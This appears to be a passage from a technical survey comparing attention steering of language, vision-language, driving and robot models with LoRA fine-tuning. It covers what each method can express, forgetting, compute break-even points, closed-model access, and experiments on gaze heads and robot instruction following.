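If a company's invoice format appears nowhere in the model's training data, steering attention to the instruction "use our invoice format" cannot supply the missing details. If the prompt also describes the format, steering may help the model follow the description. Fine-tuning on enough sample invoices could teach the model the format without a description, including conventions that nobody has written down.

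Attention steering can highlight a fact only if the prompt states it. SEKA made Qwen3-4B prefer the new fact in 99% of CounterFact prompts, but each prompt stated that fact. Guardieiro and colleagues tested InstABoost on simple instructions, and they say it is unclear whether the method would work on abstract tasks that need longer instructions or that the model's training data didn't cover.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives a small example of what a prompt can't do. A model learned to predict flips of coins whose chance of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The new task had only two possible coins. Suppose one lands heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. After ten heads in a row, the best estimate for another head is 80%, but a model with the original training should give 11/12, or 92%. More flips in the prompt can shift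 or narrow the model's estimate of the coin's bias but can't split it into two separate possibilities. Changing the weights can alter how the model updates its estimate. A steering bias acts like extra copies of tokens already in the prompt, so it probably has the same limit.

Prefix-tuning, which places trained vectors before the prompt's keys and values, has a different limit. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* proves that a prefix can't change the relative attention among the prompt's own tokens. If the prefix takes half of a head's attention, the weight on every prompt token halves. In the four-token example, "Mary" falls from 0.53 to 0.27 and "JSON" from 0.20 to 0.10. A steering bias of 1 on the instruction changes the ratio, giving each token 0.37. However, a prefix can add a vector that is not in the prompt, which a bias can't do.

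*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes changed attention patterns significantly in its experiments. The two results are compatible because a prefix changes the hidden states that later layers use to compute their queries and keys.

### A trained offset that imitates a bias

Fine-tuning can learn to do something close to attention steering. Suppose the user puts tags around the important text, and early layers add the same vector f to the hidden state of every tagged token. A LoRA correction to the key matrix can then turn f into an offset u, so that each tagged token's key becomes k + u. The correction needs only one column and one row. The new logit is

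$$\frac{q\cdot(k+u)}{\sqrt d} = \frac{q\cdot k}{\sqrt d} + \frac{q\cdot u}{\sqrt d}$$

Like a bias, the added term is the same for all tagged tokens, but it depends on the query. The following table uses u = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and d = 4.

| Query | Added to the logit | Equivalent multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.0 | 2.72 |
| (1, 1, −1, 1) | 0.5 | 1.65 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, −1, −1, 1) | −0.5 | 0.61 |

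The offset equals a constant bias only if all queries have the same dot product with u, and the approximation gets worse as the dot products vary more. If they average 4 with a standard deviation of 1, an offset that adds 2 to the logit for an average query adds 1.5 or 2.5 for queries one standard deviation away. The multiplier is then 7.4 for the average query, but 4.5 or 12.2 for the others. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their positions, which makes the offset's effect vary with the distance between them.

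A trained model could learn to boost a rule about investments only when the user asks about investments, whereas a constant bias boosts it for every query. Training can also change the values and the feed-forward networks, so the model can learn what to do with marked text as well as how much attention to give it.

*ASIDE* (2025) marks data, such as the text of an email, to help a model distinguish it from instructions. It rotates the initial vectors of all data tokens by a fixed angle, and the model learns during training to treat the two kinds of text differently. Of eight angles tried with Qwen3-8B, 90 degrees worked best, with a separation score of 71.4%.

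Fine-tuning may not be able to do everything that steering can, at least for activation steering. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) considers a block that adds F(x) to its input x. Fine-tuning the block changes F(x) but leaves x unchanged, while steering after the block changes x + F(x) as a unit. For example, fine-tuning could produce x + 2F(x), and steering could produce 2x + 2F(x). Getting 3x + 2F(x) would take both, unless F can reproduce x. On real datasets, training both together did better than training either alone.

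### The value of knowing where to look

Steering requires the relevant text to be marked, while training can teach a model to find it. In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the difference on one model, Llama-3.2-3B Instruct. Each prompt had 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. They first used the dataset's labels to identify that document and increased attention to it in the 20 heads that attended to it most. They then trained two offsets for each head, one added to all queries and one to all keys, meant to increase attention to the right document without a label identifying it.

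| Setting | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|
| Right document missing | 27.6% |
| All 20 documents, no steering | 59% |
| Trained offsets, no labels | 67.1% |
| Right document only, no steering | 84.7% |
| Right document labelled and boosted | 91.6% |

The trained offsets achieved about a quarter of the gain from labelled steering. Expanding the dot product suggests why they didn't achieve more. With offsets d_Q and d_K, the logit before division by √d is

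$$(q+d_Q)\cdot(k_j+d_K) = q\cdot k_j + d_Q\cdot k_j + q\cdot d_K + d_Q\cdot d_K$$

The last two terms are the same for every token j, so the softmax cancels them. This leaves only d_Q·k_j, a bias on each token that depends on its key but not on the current query. The question came after the documents, so it couldn't influence their keys. The offsets therefore couldn't single out the document that answered the question. They could only favour text that looks like a document over other tokens.

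This fits the measurements by Zhu and colleagues, who found that the extra attention came mainly from the sink and that attention to the wrong documents also rose slightly. The cancellation isn't exact if the software adds the offsets before rotating the queries and keys. LoRA could do better because it can change how the queries depend on the question.

### Forgetting and reversibility

Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't erase anything the model learned in training. With InstABoost, setting M to 1 restores the model's original behavior exactly. Each request can also have its own highlighted span and strength. Too strong a setting can still do harm, but only until the user turns the steering off.

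Fine-tuning can damage abilities unrelated to the new task. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune four Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models. They trained separately on five tasks, such as simplifying text and writing headlines, with 1,000 examples of each. The average score on tests of general abilities, including coding, knowledge and instruction following, fell by 15.4 points. The 14-billion-parameter model lost the most, falling from 68.3 to 47.4, slightly below the 48.1 that the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored before fine-tuning.

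Two changes to training removed most of the damage. One penalizes the model for moving its output probabilities away from the original model's. The other, called replay, mixes ordinary web text into the training data. The table gives average changes in points, with the gain on the new task measured by similarity to reference answers.

| Training method | General abilities | New task |
|---|---|---|
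| LoRA alone | −15.4 | +2.5 |
| LoRA with one replay example per training example | −5.4 | +2.4 |
| LoRA with a penalty of 0.01 | −1.2 | +1.8 |
| Both, with a penalty of 0.001 | −2.8 | +2.6 |
| Both, with a penalty of 0.01 | +0.1 | +1.5 |

A developer can therefore avoid most forgetting, but has to test for it and may have to accept a smaller gain. Riemer and colleagues suspect that few developers test a model's general abilities after fine-tuning.

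LoRA's reputation for causing little forgetting is only partly deserved. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five other methods that train few parameters and found that it caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. Comparisons with full fine-tuning are less clear. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older model that classifies text, on several tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 0.6% with LoRA and 19.9% with full fine-tuning, but final accuracy was lower with LoRA (59.5% against 64.5%), so LoRA must have learned less in the first place.

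LoRA's advantage of forgetting less can disappear when it learns as much as full fine-tuning. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared the two on Qwen2.5-1.5B using MedQA, a test of medical knowledge. Full fine-tuning taught the model 191 new answers and made it forget 264, while LoRA taught it 193 and made it forget 286. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) adds that the learning rate matters. When its experiments varied the rate, there was always a fully fine-tuned model that learned more and forgot less than LoRA.

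The breadth of the training data probably also affects how much a model forgets. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found low to moderate forgetting from instruction tuning, and less in larger models. Riemer and colleagues found more forgetting in larger models, but they trained on one narrow task at a time.

Fine-tuning lasts across requests, but some forms of it can be reversed. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) rates full fine-tuning as hard to undo, but LoRA as reversible, along with prompting and activation steering. A developer who keeps the LoRA matrices separate can remove them or use them only for some requests. LoRA can't emphasise a newly chosen sentence in each request unless its training taught the model to respond to marks in the prompt.

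### Work before the first request

PASTA needs no training, but its head profiling can take more computation than a small LoRA run. With LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads and the 1,000 examples per task that Zhang and colleagues used, profiling on all four tasks takes

$$1{,}024 \times 1{,}000 \times 4 = 4{,}096{,}000$$

evaluated examples. At the two hours that *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* gives for profiling, that would be about 570 examples per second, so the two-hour figure probably describes a smaller search.

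For comparison, a LoRA run with three passes over 1,000 examples processes 3,000 examples in total. Riemer and colleagues estimate that training on an example takes one to two times as much compute as a forward pass (running the model on the example once). The upper figure is more realistic because the training signal has to travel back through the frozen layers. At that figure, the run uses as much compute as 6,000 forward passes, and the full profiling uses at least 680 times as much as the run.

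| Method | Calculation | Forward passes or equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| PASTA, full profiling | 1,024 heads × 1,000 examples × 4 tasks | 4,096,000 |
| PASTA, layers first, 200 examples per task | 224 trials × 200 × 4 | 179,200 |
| LoRA | 1,000 examples × 3 passes × 2 | 6,000 |
| InstABoost | 20 multipliers × 100 validation examples | 2,000 |
| SpotLight at its default target | None | 0 |

The sizes of the LoRA run and the InstABoost search are assumptions. The table also counts one forward pass per evaluated example, although generating an answer takes more. PASTA's profile can serve many tasks, while LoRA needs a new run for each. PASTA would therefore match LoRA's total compute after about 680 tasks with full profiling, or 30 with the shorter search. This assumes the profile works on every task, but it did not work for GPT-J on JSON.

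### When training pays for itself

Once a developer has merged LoRA's correction into the original matrices, the model runs as fast as before. Steering usually adds some time to every request. If training takes T seconds, preparing the steering takes S seconds and steering adds Δ seconds per request, the two cost the same after

$$N = \frac{T-S}{\Delta}$$

requests. This example uses the SEKA paper's timings for Qwen3-8B, which took 0.55 seconds per request without steering. Allowing 0.55 seconds for each of the 6,000 forward passes gives 3,300 seconds of training, which rounds up to one hour with some overhead.

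| Steering method | Preparation | Added per request | Requests until LoRA is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEKA, gain already known | 120 s | 0.03 s | 116,000 |
| SEKA, ten gains tried on 500 examples | 3,020 s | 0.03 s | 19,000 |
| PASTA, heads already known | 0 s | 1.03 s | 3,500 |
| PASTA, two hours of profiling | 7,200 s | 1.03 s | LoRA is cheaper from the start |

The break-even point between LoRA and SEKA depends heavily on the training. If 50 examples are enough, training takes about three minutes, and LoRA uses less total compute than SEKA after 2,000 requests, even when the gain is already known. Each extra one-hour run, for example to try another learning rate, raises the break-even point by 120,000 requests. Adding one replay example per training example doubles the training time.

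These figures cover only computing time. If a person needs two minutes to write each example, 1,000 examples take about 33 hours of work, which will usually cost far more than an hour on one GPU. If the instruction changes, fine-tuning may also require new examples and another training run, whereas a SpotLight user only has to highlight the new text. The calculation makes sense only if both methods do the task well enough.

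### Access to the model

A developer can use either method on an open-weight model, but a user of a closed model can steer attention only if the provider offers a way to do it. PASTA needs access to the attention weights of the steered heads but not to the model's parameters or gradients, so a provider could change its own software to let users mark text for emphasis without releasing the model.

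Some providers sell fine-tuning of closed models, but OpenAI is ending its service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026. On July 2, OpenAI stopped new training by customers who hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 training examples and recommends starting with 50.

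After OpenAI's announcement, the software company Tessl reported that business customers could still fine-tune other closed models, with Google's Gemini available through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. These cloud services may change which models and training methods they offer.

A fine-tuned version of a closed model is available only as long as the provider keeps the base model running. OpenAI scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and several other models to shut down on October 23, 2026. A customer who wants the same behaviour from a replacement has to fine-tune the new model, if the provider still allows it, or put the instructions in the prompt. A developer with an open-weight model can keep the original weights and the LoRA matrices indefinitely.

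## Evidence from vision-language, driving and robot models

The softmax formula doesn't depend on what a token represents, so the same bias can highlight part of an image. A vision-language model cuts an image into small squares, called patches, and turns them into tokens in the same sequence as the words of the prompt. Adding B to the logits of the tokens that cover an object raises the attention mass on that object.

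The software first has to find those tokens. In the driving model that Prasad and colleagues steered, each token covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a 576 by 320 pixel camera frame becomes a grid with 18 columns and 10 rows. Suppose an object detector draws a box around a car from 200 to 280 pixels across and from 120 to 180 pixels down. Dividing by 32 and rounding down gives columns 6 to 8 and rows 3 to 5, counting from zero, so the highlighted span has nine tokens.

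Images allow a more direct check on steering than most text does. Researchers know what each region of a photograph contains, so they can compare the region given extra attention with the object the model names or the direction a robot moves. When a model follows an instruction to avoid commas, its answer doesn't show which words it attended to. Accuracy is a less direct measure, and in *Tinted Frames*, boosting attention to the relevant object raised accuracy by only one to three points.

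### A car's planned path

Prasad and colleagues used Alpamayo-R1, a vision-language-action model that takes images and text and produces movements. The model first writes a short explanation of what the car should do. A diffusion decoder then turns random noise into a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. In 50 simulated lane changes, the researchers located the nearest vehicle ahead and added a bias to that vehicle's tokens in the last eight layers.

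They capped the bias at 4, a multiplier of about 55, so requested strengths of 4, 8 and 10 all added 4 and gave identical paths. This confirms that the cap works, but not that the model stops responding to stronger biases. They also exempted the first four tokens of the sequence, which protects the attention sink if the software mislocates the vehicle's tokens.

In three scenes, changing the decoder's random noise moved the path by 3.23 metres on average, while steering at full strength moved it by 0.11 metres. Prasad and colleagues therefore compared steered and unsteered runs that started from the same noise, and checked that a bias of zero reproduced the original path exactly.

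The average shift grew from less than a centimetre at a bias of 0.5 to about 17 centimetres at a bias of 4. At that strength, the largest sideways shift in each scene averaged 38 centimetres, and in one scene it reached about 140 centimetres. Most of the change came after the first two seconds. When the researchers steered all 36 layers in five scenes, the largest sideways shift averaged about 2 metres, more than half the width of a typical lane.

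Prasad and colleagues don't claim that the new paths were better. The paths tended to shift towards the side where the highlighted vehicle was, which could be dangerous if the vehicle is an obstacle. The researchers didn't simulate what would happen if the car followed the new paths. They also didn't test highlighting an equal number of tokens that show empty road or another vehicle, which they call the most important missing experiment. The paths may therefore have changed because of the position or number of the boosted tokens rather than the vehicle itself.

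The written explanation did not change at any steering strength. A log of every attention call showed that the bias never reached the part of the model that writes text, so the result is not evidence that this part is robust to steering. The software added the bias by editing an attention mask. The decoder used such a mask, but the text was produced with a fused kernel that received none, and the software skipped those calls. The same fault is worth checking for whenever steering has no effect on a text model. Because the text stayed the same, a person reading the explanation would not have noticed that the path had moved.

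### Which part of an image a model describes

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, used the comparison between attended region and output most directly. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model with 1,152 attention heads, comic strips with six panels in a row. For each strip they asked what was happening in the first panel, then the second, and so on. In every head, they measured the attention mass A that the last token of the prompt gave to each panel. A head's gaze score is its average attention to the panel in question:

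$$\text{gaze score} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

The first index is the panel the question asks about, and the second is the panel that receives the attention. A head scores high only if it attends strongly to images and shifts its attention to the correct panel when the question changes. Gandikota and Bau averaged the score over 500 strips and kept the top 100 heads, about 9% of the total. Their method scores all heads together in 3,000 runs of the model, whereas PASTA's profiling needs separate runs for each head.

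They then raised the logits of one panel's tokens in these heads and lowered those of the other five panels. The question asked for the comic's main event without naming a panel. For one strip, the unsteered answer was "Cat discovers treasure map". Steering to the fifth panel gave "Cat discovers gem", and steering to the sixth gave "Cat explores space". Another model, Claude Sonnet, judged which panel each answer matched best. The next table covers 500 new strips with each panel as the target in turn, so guessing would score 16.7%.

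| Heads steered | Answers matching the target panel |
|---|---|
| 100 gaze heads | 83.1% |
| 100 heads that attend most to images in general | 69.0% |
| 100 heads whose attention to images is most concentrated | 60.2% |
| 100 random other heads from layers 20 to 35 | 14.6% |
| All 1,152 heads | 0.9% |

The second and third rows use selection rules from earlier research. With only 10 heads, the gap was wider, at 45.3% for gaze heads against 10.0% and 24.3% for those rules. The result for random heads depends on how they are drawn. When Gandikota and Bau drew them from the half of all heads with the lowest gaze scores, 38.6% of answers matched the target. That is far below the 83.1% for gaze heads, but it means steering heads outside the gaze set can have some effect. Accuracy also varied with the wording of the question, from 64.7% to 83.1% across five versions.

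Steering all the heads produced gibberish, probably because the bias was so strong. The method leaves the text's logits untouched but changes how much attention the text receives, although Gandikota and Bau say it doesn't. For a hypothetical head that gives 70% of its attention to text and 5% to each panel, the next table shows the effect of adding δ to the target panel's logits and subtracting it from the other panels' logits. The last column gives the accuracy they measured with the 100 gaze heads.

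| δ | Target panel | Other five panels | Text | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 70.0% | – |
| 1 | 14.6% | 9.9% | 75.4% | 33.2% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 79.8% |

The main experiments used a δ of 10,000, which removes all attention to text from the steered heads. Steering every head this way leaves the model unable to attend to the question or to its own answer. The failure of steering every head is therefore consistent with what happened when PASTA did the same, and it isn't evidence against SpotLight and InstABoost, which steer all heads mildly. The test of different strengths covered the gaze heads and random other heads, but not all 1,152 heads together, so a mild bias in every head has not been tested on this task.

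Steering also worked while the model was writing. Gandikota and Bau changed the target panel every 50 tokens during a 300-token description. Within a few tokens of each change, the model finished what it was describing and moved on to the new panel, although it kept numbering its descriptions 1, 2, 3. The order in which it described the panels had a correlation of 0.87 with the schedule. When a judge that wasn't given the schedule scored the same texts, the correlation was 0.59, compared with −0.14 for random heads.

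The heads found with comics also worked on photographs. With these heads steered towards the box around an object, the model named that object 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% for random heads. It did best on large objects and worst on small ones, even after the researchers had removed most of the small ones from the test. Three other model families reached 63% to 69% on the comics, but two LLaVA models stayed below 40% and Bunny-3B scored 8.3%. The LLaVA and Bunny models may have scored lower because their developers froze the image-processing component during training, but the models also differ in other ways.

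A follow-up study shows that a head can redirect an answer without being necessary for it. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sharma and colleagues (2026) put a shape and a letter in each panel of an image and asked for the letter inside a given shape, such as the star. They replaced one head's query at a time with its query from a run on another image and question. They then looked at the panel that answered the other run's question, and kept the 32 heads whose replacement most raised the output logit of the current image's letter in that panel. Replacing the queries of all 32 heads together moved the answer to that panel in 74.0% of cases, compared with 64.2% for the 100 heads chosen by gaze score. Part of the difference may come from the narrower task, since the 32 heads were selected for reading letters.

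When Gandikota and colleagues blocked these 32 heads from attending to the image, the model still gave the right letter 88.2% of the time, because tokens between the shape's name and the answer had also received information about the letter from the image. Blocking both routes reduced accuracy to 2.6%. An experiment that only removes attention can therefore make a head look unimportant even though steering it would change the answer.

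The gaze score would be easy to adapt to text. A researcher could ask about each of several passages in turn and keep the heads whose attention moves to the right one. SEKA uses a similar idea when it selects key heads by comparing relevant with irrelevant questions. But the accuracy probably wouldn't carry over to instructions, because a comic panel or the highlighted sentence in Bias in Bios contains the information the model is asked for, and an instruction usually doesn't.

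### Robots that ignore their instructions

Robot models often repeat a movement from training when given a different instruction. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this in world action models, which predict future video frames together with the robot's movements. In one such model, OpenWAM, the queries come from image patches and the keys come from the words of the instruction. The attention weights on the words add up to one, so increasing attention to one word reduces attention to other words and takes none from the image. The crowding out of context that limits steering in text models would therefore work differently in OpenWAM.

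Ji and colleagues measured attention to the words that distinguish instructions for the same scene, such as "white" in "Grasp and lift the white shoe" when the alternative is a brown shoe. They compared this attention with the robot's success rate over 20 attempts at each of 24 instructions, using the original model and a version trained further to follow instructions. The correlation was −0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.21. The further training raised success from 11.1% to 47.8% on a slightly larger set of scenes, but attention to the distinguishing words hardly changed.

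The researchers only observed attention in this part of their work, so the results don't show whether changing it would change what the robot does. The distinguishing words received about 0.15% of the attention on average. A multiplier of 10 would raise that to about 1.5%, which may be far outside the range that occurred naturally. The measurement also averages over 30 layers of 24 heads each, so it could hide a strong effect in a few heads. With only 12 scenes, a modest overall correlation could have gone undetected.

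In the same paper, Ji and colleagues did change attention in another robot model, Motus. They ran pairs of instructions that differed in one word, for example in which arm to use. In layers 1 to 10, they replaced the instruction's keys with those from the other instruction but kept the original values. This changed how the model distributed its attention over the words without changing the content it received from them. The robot switched to the other instruction's behaviour in 28 of 36 runs. Replacing the values instead never caused a switch. Replacing only the key of the word that differed caused 27 switches.

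Attention can control a robot's behaviour, but the amount of attention in a layer poorly predicted the effect of intervening there. Attention to the instruction peaked in layers 24 to 28, where interventions had almost no effect. The 36 runs used only six pairs of instructions, which the researchers selected from 87 because the robot responded to the change of wording. A new key changes the logit by a different amount for each patch, so the result doesn't show that a constant bias would work.

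Other studies describe attention errors that occur alongside action errors in robots. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), the instruction changed from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, but attention stayed on the tomato sauce and the robot grasped it. *DeRail* (2026) reports that attention can also stay on the old target when the instruction changes during a task. Both findings are observational, with no test of whether the attention errors caused the action errors.

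Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found a case where the robot model π0.5 attended to the right object but reached for the wrong place. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another one, then repeated the instruction. Attention from the object's name followed it to its new position, but the arm usually went to the old one. They then blocked one connection at a time, which is the same as adding a bias of minus infinity.

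| Connection blocked | Moved object reached, out of 200 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| From image tokens to the instruction | 0 |
| From action tokens to the instruction | 64 |

The instruction therefore helped the arm find the object by way of the image tokens, but its direct connection to the action tokens pulled the arm back to the place learned in training. In the last row, the action tokens' attention to the moved object had hardly changed, so a map of that attention would not have predicted the improvement.

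Strengthening the whole instruction can make a robot arm reach more often for where an object used to be. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that compares the predictions with and without the instruction and amplifies the difference, as Selective Prompt Anchoring does for text. For a can of alphabet soup, successful reaches fell from 21 to 5 out of 50 because the arm went more often to the can's old position. Their own method amplifies the instruction's effect through the image and removes its direct effect. On a set of ten tasks with moved objects, it raised success from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the original tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%.

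Text models have no action tokens, but highlighting a phrase can also have more than one effect. In the CounterFact example, highlighting only the name "Kevin Garnett" might strengthen the model's learned association with basketball, while highlighting the sentence about baseball favours the new fact. Highlighting the name alone would show whether the alphabet soup problem also occurs in text.
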